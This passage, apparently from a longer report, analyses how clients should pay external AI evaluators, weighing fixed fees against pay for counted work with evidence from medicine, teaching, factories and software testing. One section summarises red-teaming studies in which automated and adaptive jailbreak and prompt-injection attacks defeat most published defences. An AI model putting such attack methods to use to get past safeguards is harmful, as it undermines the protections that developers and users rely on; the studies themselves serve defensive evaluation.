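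Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up the common mistake of calling a measure good because it correlates with what the employer wants. A division's earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but a manager paid for earnings can still neglect the long term. Similarly, a firm's records may show that it found more dangers in engagements with more test runs, simply because it ran more tests on its most capable models. A client can't learn from such records what would happen if it paid for more runs.

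### When probing and test work compete

Gibbons points out that this simple version leaves out tasks that compete for a worker's attention, which is exactly the difficulty with AI evaluators. Budde extends the measure to that case. (His printed formula lacks an inverse in the denominator. The corrected version reproduces the three-quarters that he gets in his own example, and the figures below use it.)

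The table uses the same evaluator as before, with a displacement rate of 0.5 and own motivation of 10. Under a fixed fee, the surplus from this evaluator was 50.7 below the ideal. The weights for prompts and hours are guesses that a client would have to replace with its own.

| Count | Weight on test work, probing | Share if k = 0 | Best rate if k = 0.5 | Share if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 1, 0 | 14% | −1 | 1% |
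| Documented prompts | 1, 0.1 | 21% | −0.2 | Less than 0.1% |
| Hours, half of probing registered | 1, 0.5 | 56% | 4 | 16% |
| Hours, all probing registered | 1, 1 | 84% | 7 | 64% |

The share is a squared quantity, so it doesn't show whether the best rate is positive or negative. The 1% share for test runs comes from a negative rate, so a client should look at the best rate before the share.

When a count registers half of all probing, a rate of 4 leads the evaluator to do 4 more units of test work and exactly as much probing as before, because the pay for probing just offsets the extra fatigue. In this model, pay for a count increases probing only if the count's weight on probing, relative to its weight on test work, is greater than the displacement rate. A client who excludes hours without results from the count may therefore end up with a contract that rewards only test work in practice,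 even though its wording covers both.

Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, compares measures equally affected by luck. He proves that when workers dislike risk, the measure matching the employer's values is sure to be the best only if all tasks are equally difficult and don't affect each other. For clients with risk-averse evaluators, this result matters more when they pay for findings, which depend a good deal on luck, than when they pay for counts that software keeps, where luck matters little.

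### Seven minutes and nine minutes

Baker's measure assumes that each unit of counted work is worth something. Doctors who look for bowel cancer have studied for twenty years whether more inspection finds more. In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and examines the lining while pulling the camera back out. The aim is to find small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. The withdrawal time is easy to record, unlike the doctor's attention.

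*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay et al., 2006) compared 12 experienced specialists in one large practice. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, those who took longer than six minutes on average to withdraw the scope found adenomas in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the quicker ones. Professional societies made six minutes their minimum. But the study compared different doctors, and the slower ones may have found more because they were more careful.

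A hospital then asked all 42 of its doctors who performed colonoscopies to spend at least seven minutes on withdrawal (Sawhney and colleagues, 2008, *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time*). Over 23,910 procedures, the share of examinations that met this minimum rose from 65% to almost 100%, excluding those in which the doctor also treated something. The number of polyps found per examination, 0.48 at the start, did not rise significantly, either overall or for any size of polyp.

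*Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020) reports the opposite result, from a randomised trial of 1,027 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 36.6% of the patients randomly assigned to a nine-minute withdrawal and in 27.1% of those assigned to six minutes. The difference was larger for less experienced doctors, who found adenomas in 36.8% of patients with nine minutes and 23.5% with six.

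The studies' different outcome measures can't explain their disagreement, because the trial also found more polyps per examination (1.1 against 0.9). The size of the change is a better explanation. The trial added three minutes to every examination in one group, whereas about two-thirds of examinations at Sawhney's hospital already met the rule. If the rule added two minutes to each of the others, the average rose by only 0.7 minutes.

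*Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (Khader, Artoul and colleagues, 2026) compared 107 doctors in Israel and found that detection was about 1.5 percentage points higher for each additional minute that a doctor usually took, with smaller gains beyond seven minutes. If that rate applied, doctors following Sawhney's rule might have found adenomas in about one more patient in a hundred by taking an extra 0.7 minutes. Sawhney's study had no comparison group and could easily have missed such a small effect, so its result is weaker evidence against longer inspection than it first appears.

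How the doctors used the time may also matter. In the trial, they paced the withdrawal with a timer, which spread the extra minutes along the bowel. A doctor who only has to reach seven minutes can look as quickly as before and wait at the end. Nobody has shown that Sawhney's doctors did this, but a writer in NEJM Journal Watch similarly concluded from the limited effect of monitoring withdrawal time that longer withdrawals presumably need better technique too. The trial also has a weakness, since a doctor who knows that the timer is set to nine minutes may also try harder.

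Some researchers have measured what doctors miss by examining the same patient twice. *Reduced Adenoma Miss Rate With 9-Minute vs 6-Minute Withdrawal Times* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of this kind with 733 people. The first pass missed 14.5% of adenomas when it took nine minutes and 36.6% when it took six. The comparison somewhat understates what the nine-minute pass missed, because the second look after it took only six minutes, and a shorter look finds fewer of the remaining adenomas. A smaller trial, described by NEJM Journal Watch, avoided this problem by giving all 200 patients the same six-minute second look. Its four highly skilled doctors missed 48% of adenomas when the first pass took three minutes and 23% when it took six.

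On balance, the evidence suggests that doctors find more when someone else sets a longer time and the extra time makes up for hurried work. The evidence is much less informative about paying for time. None of these studies paid doctors by the minute, so the doctors had no reason to stretch the time for its own sake. The trials are closer to a client fixing the length of an engagement than to a client paying by the hour.

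Khader and colleagues also explain that removing a polyp takes time, so a discovery lengthens the examination and old logs can mislead. Doctors found adenomas in 7.7% of patients in the quarter of their 31,780 examinations with the shortest recorded times, and in 36.5% in the longest quarter. To avoid this problem, the researchers measured each doctor's usual speed only in examinations where the doctor found no polyp and took no tissue. AI evaluators also write more prompts after they notice something, so a client who plots documented prompts against findings will see an upward slope even if writing more prompts never led to a finding.

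### Scripted and exploratory software testing

The example gives probing two and a half times the value of test work. Experiments with software testers are the closest evidence on whether that ratio is reasonable. They compare exploratory testing, the software equivalent of probing, with test cases that a tester writes in advance.

Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed*, repeat a 2007 experiment in which 79 students looked for real and planted faults in a text editor. Each student had one 90-minute session with test cases prepared beforehand and one without, called exploratory testing. The students found about as many faults either way, but the test cases led to more false reports. The replication, with 51 students and no time limit, again showed no difference in the number of faults found. Exploratory testing took less work in total because nobody had to design test cases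 first.

Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, gave both methods the same total time. This time the exploratory testers found significantly more faults, including more of the severe ones and more of the hard-to-detect ones. The 70 participants were 46 students chosen for their good marks and 24 professionals, who were split evenly between the two groups.

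The experiments suggest that exploratory testing saves the time needed to prepare scripts but finds no more per hour once the scripts exist. This counts against the claim that probing is the more valuable task. If an hour of probing and an hour of test runs were each worth 7, a count of runs would capture 50% of the attainable surplus in Baker's simple version, and a count of hours that registered only half of the probing would capture 90%. Even with a displacement rate of 0.5, some pay for runs would be justified under the break-even rule, because each hour of runs would add 7 and displace probing worth 3.5.

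Two differences limit how far these results apply to AI models. The students used judgment to write their own test cases, whereas an AI evaluator's later runs often repeat earlier ones. It is also fairly clear what a text editor should do, so its testers can recognise a fault. The experiments therefore can't show how well either method would find a danger that nobody has described yet. They also didn't vary pay, and all the participants knew that the aim was to find faults.

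Itkonen and Mäntylä also cite a review of testing research that found that combining different testers helped more than combining different techniques. If this holds for AI models, it may be better to count the people who have independently attacked a model than to count the attacks. The number of people would also be harder to inflate.

### Extra inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to more than double inspections of a randomly chosen set of industrial plants. The regulator cited these plants more often for breaking pollution limits, but it was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, those that emitted at least five times the limit.

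The regulator normally chose which plants to inspect, using what it knew about them to look for the worst offenders. The extra visits went to plants chosen at random and turned up many ordinary violations, but the regulator seems to have already known where to look for the serious ones.

An AI evaluator who adds runs from a fixed list does something similar, because the list doesn't depend on what she has learned about the model. The Gujarat result suggests that such runs may add entries to the report without making the most serious finding more likely. It also counts against paying per finding, because citations rose but the discovery of extreme polluters did not.

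The experiment is evidence about lost targeting, though, not about pay. It gave the inspectors no reason to neglect other work and no say in which plants received the extra visits. An evaluator paid per run still chooses what to run. She might choose well, and the extra runs would then do more good than the extra inspections did, or she might choose whatever takes the least time. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

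### Fixed, automated and adaptive attacks on AI models

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 challenges on Crucible, a platform where users try to break the security of language models. Automated attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual attacks were often about five times faster than automated ones.

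The figures favour automation, but users chose whether to automate their attacks. Only about 5% did, and they may well have been the most skilled. Each challenge also had a known goal, so an attacker could tell at once whether an attempt had worked. Software does best under those conditions because it can try thousands of variants and keep the ones that get closer. An evaluator probing for an unknown danger doesn't get that feedback.

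*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing scripted tests with a search for weaknesses. The researchers took 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the defences had let through almost no attacks when their inventors tested them. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

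A fixed set of attacks can evidently give very reassuring results about a defence that fails against an attacker who adapts. But the researchers probably also worked harder on each defence than its inventors had, so adaptation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The result also doesn't show that people are better attackers than software, because some of the adaptive attacks were automated searches and others relied on human exploration.

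This is a problem for a client who counts test runs, because an automated search that learns from each failure and a script that repeats the same task can produce identical totals. The count would track discovery better if it left out repeats and recorded how often a result changed the next attempt, though an evaluator could soon learn to fake that too. Both studies looked for kinds of failure that the attackers already knew. Both also used models from 2025 or earlier, and software may since have caught up with the people who were faster by hand.

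### Trying out a count on planted flaws

A client who doubts all these analogies can test its own count. It needs models with deliberately planted flaws, so that it knows whether testers find them. It can then assign some testers 100 runs and others 1,000, or give some two days and others four, and compare the share of flaws each group finds. The client has to assign these amounts at random. If the testers choose, those who have already noticed something will ask for more, and the client will repeat the mistake that Khader and colleagues took care to avoid.

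Such a trial can be too small to be useful. By the usual calculation, the client would need about 370 planted flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between six and nine minutes (27% against 37%). It would need about 54 in each group for a difference as large as the one between three and six minutes (52% of flaws found against 77%). It would need more if several flaws were planted in the same model, because a tester who finds one is more likely to find the next. A large evaluation firm could manage the smaller trial over a year, but a developer with four engagements could not.

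The flaws would also have to resemble the dangers that worry the client. Someone who plants a flaw knows what it looks like and will tend to choose one that a script could test for, which makes scripted runs look more effective than they are. Having people outside the testing team design the flaws would help, as would including some that appear only after several steps.

Even a well-designed trial only shows how well the count predicts discoveries when nobody is paid for it. A tester given 1,000 runs will try to make them useful. Once she is paid per run, she has a reason to choose the quickest ones, and the count may predict discoveries less well than it did in the trial.

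## What happened when workers were paid on countable inputs

Nobody in the colonoscopy or pollution studies was paid for a higher count. In four other studies the pay itself changed, and researchers measured whether the rewarded work grew and whether some of the unrewarded work shrank. The employers paid for units made, medical checks recorded, exam results and days attended. Exam results are an outcome, so that study is a less direct guide to paying for counted inputs than the other three.

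### Factory workers with a bonus for speed

The closest match to the two-task model comes from five factories in Fujian, China. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, offered a bonus for speed to 126 workers who packed clocks and electronic devices or did simple assembly. Managers knew how many units each worker finished, but they inspected no more than 5% of the units and did not record who had made them. A worker could therefore take less care with almost no risk.

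On one day, each worker earned extra for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% higher than normal output. On another day, she got only a letter encouraging her to work hard. Half the workers, chosen at random, had the bonus first. The bonus was about 40% of base pay. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and noted who had made it.

Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2%. It also raised the defect rate by 72.4%, according to the regression that Hong and colleagues emphasise. In the simple averages, the defect rate rose by only about a third, from 1.2% with the letter to 1.6% with the bonus. If the bonus had no effect, a difference of this size would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

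The two figures differ partly because the regression uses logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, and workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours, so the researchers added one ten-millionth to every defect rate. On the resulting scale, an hour with no defects is extremely far from an hour with a 1% defect rate. If six hours in every hundred went from no defects to a 1% defect rate, the regression would show a rise of about 70%. Hong and colleagues report that their conclusion holds when they change the added number or use the plain defect rate. Quality probably did fall, but a third is a safer estimate of the size of the fall than 72%, even though the simple averages mix tasks of different difficulty.

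The factories may still have benefited from the bonus. Suppose a worker makes 100 units, each with at most one defect, and 1.2% of them are bad. With the bonus she makes 116, of which 1.6% are bad. She has made about 15 more good units and 0.7 more bad ones. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, this is an improvement unless a bad unit does more than about 23 times as much harm as a good one does good. A faulty wall clock surely doesn't do that much harm. But a danger that an AI evaluator misses could easily do that much more harm than an extra test run does good, and then the same small loss of care would outweigh the benefit of the extra runs.

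Nearly all the effect came from workers who normally earned a fixed hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29.0% and, in the regression, their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers already on a piece rate raised their output by only 3.7%, with no significant change in defects. The journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also finds a statistically significant loss of quality only among fixed-wage workers.

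Hong and colleagues suggest that workers on a piece rate were already producing about as much as they could. The multitask model predicts that these workers should also have already moved effort from quality to quantity, which may explain the result by leaving less effort on quality for a further bonus to displace. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the factories gave their workers different tasks and base pay was not randomly assigned. Either way, the workers on a fixed wage are the better comparison for most AI evaluation firms, whose testers earn a salary.

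The encouraging letter by itself raised output by about 9% over an ordinary day. Defects showed no rise in the regression that compares each worker with herself, although the simple average rose from 0.9% to 1.2%. If the regression is right, workers could speed up somewhat without making more mistakes, and the reward for speed caused the damage to quality.

### Family doctors and the UK's list of targets

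Each group of factory workers took part for about three days, but family doctors in the UK have had much longer to adjust to their incentives. Since 2004, the Quality and Outcomes Framework has tied as much as a quarter of their income to a list of targets. Most of the clinical targets reward doctors for doing and recording particular things, such as measuring the blood pressure of patients with diabetes.

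*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) followed 42 activities in the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. The scheme rewarded 23 of them but not the other 19. For each activity, the researchers projected the trend from the three years up to spring 2003 and compared it with what doctors actually did.

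| Activity | First year of the scheme, against projection | Third year, against projection |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurements | +14.5 points | +3.9 points |
| Unrewarded measurements | +0.3 (not significant) | −5.6 points |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 points | +2.9 points |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 (not significant) | −1.7 points |

The points are percentage points of eligible patients. By the third year, the average unrewarded measurement was further below its trend than the average rewarded one was above its own. Doran and colleagues call the harm small, which is fair for any one activity. The total harm could be larger, because targets can cover only part of what a doctor does.

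Unrewarded care didn't get worse in absolute terms. In 2000–01, practices had a blood sugar result on file for 25% of their patients with high blood pressure. Six years later they had one for 78%, but the trend before the scheme would have taken them to 91%. The finding of neglect depends on how far that trend would have continued, and because the scheme started everywhere at once, there were no practices without it to compare with. Doran and colleagues tested their method by predicting the last year before the scheme from the two years before that. The errors were small, but predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting four. Five of the 17 rewarded measurements also ended up below their projections, which a lack of payment can't explain. Some displacement is still the most likely explanation, since the unrewarded activities fell short by more, but the projections probably exaggerate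 it.

Five of the six largest first-year gains in rewarded work were in recording whether patients smoked, which takes a moment and which only the practice itself checks. Some of this increase may have come from doctors writing down answers to questions they already asked. Paying testers for documented prompts could easily have the same effect. The client would see more prompts in the log and might conclude that the testers had done more work, when they had only recorded more of what they already did.

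A researcher who had stopped after the first year would have reported large gains and no drawbacks. A client who tests a piece rate in a single engagement could miss the drawbacks too, because testers may need time to learn which work no longer pays.

### Kenyan teachers and exam prizes

For two years, a Dutch charity offered teachers in western Kenya prizes for their pupils' exam results. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, compared 50 schools chosen at random for the programme with 50 others. Every upper-grade teacher in a winning school got a prize, such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary.

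To discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away from the exams, the charity's formula gave each absent pupil a low mark, about 13 out of 100 on average. Pupils who sat the exams averaged 38. A school could therefore gain about 25 marks for each extra pupil it persuaded to turn up, even if it taught them nothing more.

By the second year, the programme schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the formula. (A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil past about 4% of the others.) Glewwe and colleagues calculate that about two-thirds of the gain came from higher attendance at the exam. The rest came from better marks, probably in part because of exam technique. Pupils in the programme schools did better on difficult multiple-choice questions, where they could guess, but their gain on questions that needed a written answer was smaller and not statistically significant.

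The charity also set an exam that didn't count towards the teachers' prizes. In the second year, the programme's estimated effect on those marks was almost exactly zero, though the estimate is imprecise and consistent with a gain or loss of a tenth of a standard deviation. Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time with or without the prizes, and they set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. Once the prizes stopped, the gain on the prize formula disappeared.

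The rewarded measure rose without a clear fall in anything else. This is evidence of padding and narrow effort, which are separate problems from displacement. Glewwe and colleagues point out that the broader measures should have fallen if the two kinds of effort had been substitutes. The timetable may explain why they didn't. Kenyan schools usually hold preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so the extra sessions took little time from ordinary lessons. In the model's terms, the displacement rate was probably close to zero. An AI evaluator with free evenings could also write more prompts without probing less, but an engagement of a few weeks probably leaves few free evenings.

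### Indian teachers paid to turn up

The strongest case for paying for an input comes from village schools in Rajasthan, India. Each school had one teacher and about 20 pupils, so it closed when the teacher was absent, which happened on 44% of days. Seva Mandir, the charity that ran the schools, had tried scolding absent teachers and threatening to dismiss them.

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, tested tying teachers' pay to attendance. In 57 schools chosen at random, Seva Mandir gave the teacher a camera that stamped its pictures with the date and time. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. A teacher earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days and 50 rupees for each day after that. In 56 comparison schools, teachers earned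 a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

Over 30 months of surprise visits, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the comparison schools. Average pay was about the same in both groups, so the improvement cost very little beyond the cameras.

Teachers could have responded by turning up and doing nothing. To check, the visitors noted whether the teacher was in the classroom, had used the blackboard and was talking to the pupils. They found no significant difference between the camera schools and the comparison schools. These measures are crude, and the visitors could take them only in schools that were open. But if the cameras had mainly brought in lazy teachers on days they would otherwise have missed, teaching should have looked worse in the camera schools.

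Children in the camera schools received about 30% more days of teaching. After a year, they scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on language and mathematics tests. Teachers earned nothing for these scores, so they had no financial reason to coach pupils for the tests. That makes the gain more convincing than the larger gain on the Kenyan prize formula.

The model can explain why paying for an input worked here. A teacher can't teach from home, but once she has walked to school and has 20 children in front of her, teaching takes little extra effort. Attendance therefore makes teaching easier, so the two are complements. Since she taught as usual on the days she came, each extra day of attendance brought roughly one extra day of teaching. When tasks are complements, as in the earlier example, the best rate for the counted work is higher than that work is worth by itself.

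Some details of the job helped the scheme work. The extra teaching needed hardly any preparation because lessons followed a routine, and one teacher told the researchers that he chose the day's activities on his way to school. The count was also hard to inflate. A teacher who wanted to fake a day still needed eight children and five hours, so faking it saved little effort over teaching. Documentation took only two photographs a day, which used almost no teaching time.

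A day rate for AI evaluators might work similarly if they can use the model only in a secure room at the developer's office. A tester can't probe the model unless she is in the room, so paying her for days there rewards something that probing requires. Once there, though, she can still spend the day on scripted runs, and probing remains hard because following an odd transcript takes more thought than teaching a familiar lesson.

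### How often displacement appears

The four studies don't show how common displacement is, since researchers tend to look where they expect to find it. Hong and colleagues review earlier research and call the results mixed. They list five studies of ordinary workplace data that give the theory some support, and a sixth, on American health insurers, that found no noticeable effect on either rewarded or unrewarded care. Three field experiments that paid for quantity found no change in quality. In another, people on a piece rate did better work than those on a flat wage.

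This list covers research up to about 2014 and doesn't average the results, so a client can't use it to estimate the odds that quality will fall. Hong and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because workers protect quality when they know someone can see it. In a well-known American study, fitters paid per windscreen had to replace faulty ones at their own expense. Two members of Hong's team had earlier run a bonus experiment in one of the Fujian factories, using tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality.

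They also cite an experiment in which an economics journal paid referees (the academics who review papers before publication) to report on time. The referees worked faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their comments to authors, who didn't, became slightly shorter.

This explanation fits the pay studies fairly well. The Fujian workers thought nobody could trace their defects, and nobody routinely collected figures on the doctors' unrewarded work. But the tasks and workplaces also differed in other ways, and none of the experiments varied only how visible the unrewarded work was. If the explanation is right, AI evaluators are a worrying case, because a client can usually see the prompts a tester wrote but not the leads she dropped.

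Financial auditors might seem a better comparison than factory workers because they look for problems that may not exist, keep detailed records and often work to a time budget for each part of the job. A time budget can act a little like a piece rate. An auditor who completes and documents every planned step on time looks efficient, while one who spends an afternoon on a strange invoice has to explain the overrun. If overruns hurt an auditor's prospects, the model predicts that a tight budget will reduce unplanned investigation. Heavier documentation requirements should have the same effect if the writing takes time away from looking, though good records also help reviewers catch mistakes.

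Surveys that ask auditors whether they have cut corners under a tight budget are weaker evidence for this prediction than the experiments. Such answers can be wrong, because people may hide what they did or blame the budget for their own carelessness. In the Kenyan study, three-quarters of the teachers interviewed told Glewwe and colleagues that the prizes had led them to set more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference between the two groups of schools. Even honest answers would not show how a tight budget affects audit quality, because auditors with tight budgets may also have different clients. Finding out would require varying budgets at random and then checking what the auditors missed.

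### How close these jobs are to AI evaluation

Whether a piece rate would displace probing depends on how much the paid and unpaid tasks compete for the same hours, how much the unpaid task matters, and whether workers care about it. Nobody seems to have measured these three factors for AI evaluators, so the last row of the table is a judgement based on how evaluators work.

| Job | Do the tasks compete for time? | Value of the unpaid task | Do workers care about it? |
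|---|---|---|---|
| Factory work | Yes, care slows each unit | Below that of output, unless defects are very costly | Enough to keep most units free of defects |
| Family medicine in the UK | Probably, within a consultation | Varies with the activity | Probably, since unrewarded care kept improving |
| Teaching in Kenya | Little, with preparation outside lessons | High, if it means lasting learning | Unclear, with a fifth absent on a typical day |
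| Teaching in Rajasthan | No, teaching needs attendance | High, since learning is the purpose | Many said so, but flat pay left 42% absent |
| AI evaluation (judgement) | Yes for written prompts, much less for automated runs | Highest when looking for unknown dangers | Probably |

The first point depends on which input the client counts. Adding a bonus for each documented prompt to a tester's salary looks most like the bonus for the Fujian workers on a fixed wage, because each prompt takes some of her own time. Payment for automated runs looks more like the Kenyan formula. It may displace little probing, but a firm can easily raise the total without learning anything, as the schools did by getting more pupils to sit the exam.

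The second point, the value of the unpaid task, is harder to judge. In the factories, the extra output mattered more than the loss of care. In Rajasthan, the unpaid task was teaching, the purpose of the job, and paying for attendance still helped because it didn't take time from teaching. The value of the unpaid task therefore determines how much a client loses if paid work displaces it, but doesn't by itself settle whether to pay for countable work. The loss may be small for an AI evaluator checking a fixed list of known refusals, but it could be most of the engagement's value for one looking for a danger that nobody has described.

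AI evaluators probably care more about their unpaid task than people who pack clocks do. In the two-task model, stronger motivation increases the amount of unpaid work but doesn't change how much of it is lost under a piece rate. If the strength of a tester's own motivation, m, doubles from 10 to 20 in the earlier example, her probing under a fixed fee doubles from 6.67 units to 13.33, but a piece rate of 3 still reduces it by 2 units. The British results are consistent with this, since doctors presumably care about their patients and still seem to have let some unrewarded work slip.

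Paying for a count could also weaken workers' own motivation. Duflo and colleagues looked for this in Rajasthan and found no sign of it in how teachers behaved once they were at school. Many of the teachers liked the scheme, partly because neighbours stopped asking them to do other jobs during school hours. This is reassuring about paying for attendance, but it is weaker evidence about paying for each prompt, which a tester could take as a sign that her client values the log more than her judgment.

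No data on how pay changes the work of AI evaluators seem to exist, and the Fujian and Rajasthan results conflict. A large evaluation firm could collect some by running a version of the factory experiment. It would pay each tester a salary alone in some engagements and a salary plus a bonus per prompt in others, in random order. Someone outside the team would then read the full transcripts for promising leads that the tester dropped. The experiment would need to run for more than one round, because the harms in the UK appeared only after the first year and the Kenyan teachers took until the second to learn how the prizes worked.

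## Choosing between a fixed fee and pay for counted work

A client usually has to agree on pay terms before it knows how its evaluators will respond. To apply the break-even rule, the client has to estimate the displacement rate, k, and the values of counted work and probing. It also needs some idea of the evaluators' own motivation, m, because a fixed fee relies on it entirely.

### From a list of tasks to a rate

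The client starts by listing everything it wants from the engagement, including work that produces nothing to count. The list depends on why it is hiring outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). In one, outsiders test a model's safety using their own methods, and in the other, they add to a developer's testing capacity. Probing belongs near the top of the list if the outsiders are hired to try something different, but it may hardly appear if they are hired to help carry out the developer's existing test plan.

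Next, the client estimates what one more hour of each task is worth. It can ask the people who will use the report what they would cut if the engagement lost a day. Suppose they value an hour of documented prompts at $80 and would give up two and a half such hours to keep one hour of probing. Probing is then worth $200 an hour, the same 4-to-10 ratio as in the earlier two-task example. A client who can't name dollar figures can still use the ratio. In this example, a piece rate is worth paying only if an extra hour of documentation takes less than 0.4 hours from probing.

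To estimate k without an experiment, the client can ask where the extra hour would come from. A tester might take 12 minutes of it from probing, 18 minutes from checking whether failed runs were genuine, and the other 30 from her evenings. The displacement rate is then 0.2 for probing and 0.3 for checking. Both tasks are uncounted, so the client has to subtract the value of each. If probing is worth $200 an hour and checking $100, the best rate is 80 − 0.2 × 200 − 0.3 × 100 = $10 an hour, or $1.67 a prompt if she documents six an hour. Leaving out checking would give $40 an hour, or $6.67 a prompt, which is four times too high.

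The best evidence of an evaluator's own motivation is how she worked when she was previously paid a fixed fee. Refusing payment is a weaker sign. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that some decline it. An organisation that turns down a fee clearly has other reasons to do the work, but its testers still draw salaries and may vary widely in how much they care.

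A piece rate can also shift the effort of strongly motivated workers. *Job Design, Learning & Intrinsic Motivation* (2021) models workers who enjoy their jobs partly because they learn from them. In the model, incentive pay leaves this motivation intact but moves effort from learning to output. Much of probing is learning how a particular AI model behaves, so a tester on a piece rate could remain keen and still do less of this learning.

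When setting the rate, the client should count only what the evaluator earns from one more unit after expenses. If a test run costs the evaluator $3 in computing power and the client pays $3 for it, the evaluator has no financial reason to add runs. If the client pays $5, the effective piece rate is $2. A contract that reimburses computing costs at their actual price is therefore much closer to a fixed fee than it looks.

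### How much depends on k

The table below uses the two-task example again, with test work worth 4 a unit, probing worth 10 a unit and m = 10. It shows the best rate for an exact count and for a noisy one (r·s² = 1). The last two columns show the change in surplus compared with a fixed fee, assuming an exact count.

| k | Best rate, no noise | Best rate, r·s² = 1 | Change in surplus at the best rate | Change in surplus at a rate of 2 |
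|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6 | 3.06 | +18.8 | +10.4 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | +8.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.02 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9.4 |

Above k = 0.4, the table shows zero in place of the impractical negative rate from equation (7).

Noise roughly halves the best rate in this example. The count might be noisy for a freelancer who loses days to outages, but the column without noise is the better guide for a large firm.

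The possible gains from a piece rate are also small. At k = 0.2, the surplus under a fixed fee is 200, and the best piece rate adds 2.1, about 1%. If the client pays that same rate when k is 0.6, it loses 9.4 out of 150. A client who thinks 0.2 and 0.6 equally likely should pay no piece rate, because any positive rate would lose more at 0.6 than it would gain at 0.2. This holds for motivated evaluators, who do plenty of work anyway, but the choice of pay matters much more with unmotivated ones.

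### What a pilot could show

The closest thing to a measured displacement rate comes from doctors in Quebec. Most specialists there used to earn a fee for each clinical service and nothing for teaching or administration. In 1999 the province offered them a daily payment plus fees averaging 41% of the old ones. *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives* (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008) compares 423 specialists who switched with 1,697 who didn't. It estimates that switching reduced time spent on patients by 1.14 hours a week and increased teaching and administration by 0.53 hours. The displacement rate is therefore 0.53/1.14, or 0.46, slightly above the break-even point in the example.

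This figure probably overstates pure displacement, because the daily payment also covered teaching and administration. Doctors may have done more of both because they were now paid for it. Time spent on research, which neither scheme paid for, fell by 0.77 hours a week. If lower fees had simply freed time for unpaid work, research should have risen. Similarly, if a client pays testers by the day but doesn't accept probing as an activity on the invoice, testers might spend less time on it.

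The estimate is also imprecise. If the errors in the two changes are independent, the data are compatible with any displacement rate from about −0.25 to 1.2. When Dumont and colleagues used general practitioners as the comparison group instead, their results implied a rate of 0.68, but the general practitioners' hours were already on a different trend before the reform. The specialists also chose whether to switch (each hospital department had to agree unanimously), so those who did may not be typical.

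An evaluation firm could avoid this last problem by varying its testers' pay at random. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (Shearer 2004) describes such an experiment with only nine tree planters in British Columbia. Each planter worked under both a piece rate and a fixed wage on similar ground, so the comparison didn't depend on some planters being faster than others. Over 120 planter-days, output was about 20% higher on the piece rate, with a standard error of less than two percentage points.

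When the firm compares a salary with a bonus per prompt, as suggested earlier, it could lower the salary under the bonus terms so that a typical tester earns the same total either way. Amouzou Agbe and Shearer (2022), in *Workers responses to piece-rate reductions and increases*, made a similar change with tree planters, lowering the piece rate and adding a base wage in one experiment and raising the piece rate in another. The models should be about equally hard to test under each set of terms.

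Each set of pay terms should last for whole weeks. *Fixed Wages, Piece Rates, and Intertemporal Productivity* reports that planters on piece rates became 3% to 5% less productive over consecutive working days, while those on fixed wages did not. A firm that compared Mondays on a bonus with Fridays on a salary would confuse the effect of pay with the effect of fatigue.

The log would record the counted work, but the firm would have to measure probing separately. Testers could keep a time diary and put each half-hour under one of several headings, so that they don't guess which heading matters. Or an observer who doesn't know the pay terms could classify recordings of their screens. Someone other than whoever pays the testers should collect the diaries. The doctors in Quebec reported their hours to a professional body that had no part in paying them, so they had little reason to misstate those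 hours.

Suppose the bonus raises the time spent on documented prompts from 16 to 20 hours a week and lowers the time spent probing from 12 to 10. Dividing the two hours lost by the four gained gives k = 0.5. The firm should use only changes caused by pay. Energetic testers probably do more of both kinds of work, so comparing testers with one another could make the tasks look like complements when they are substitutes.

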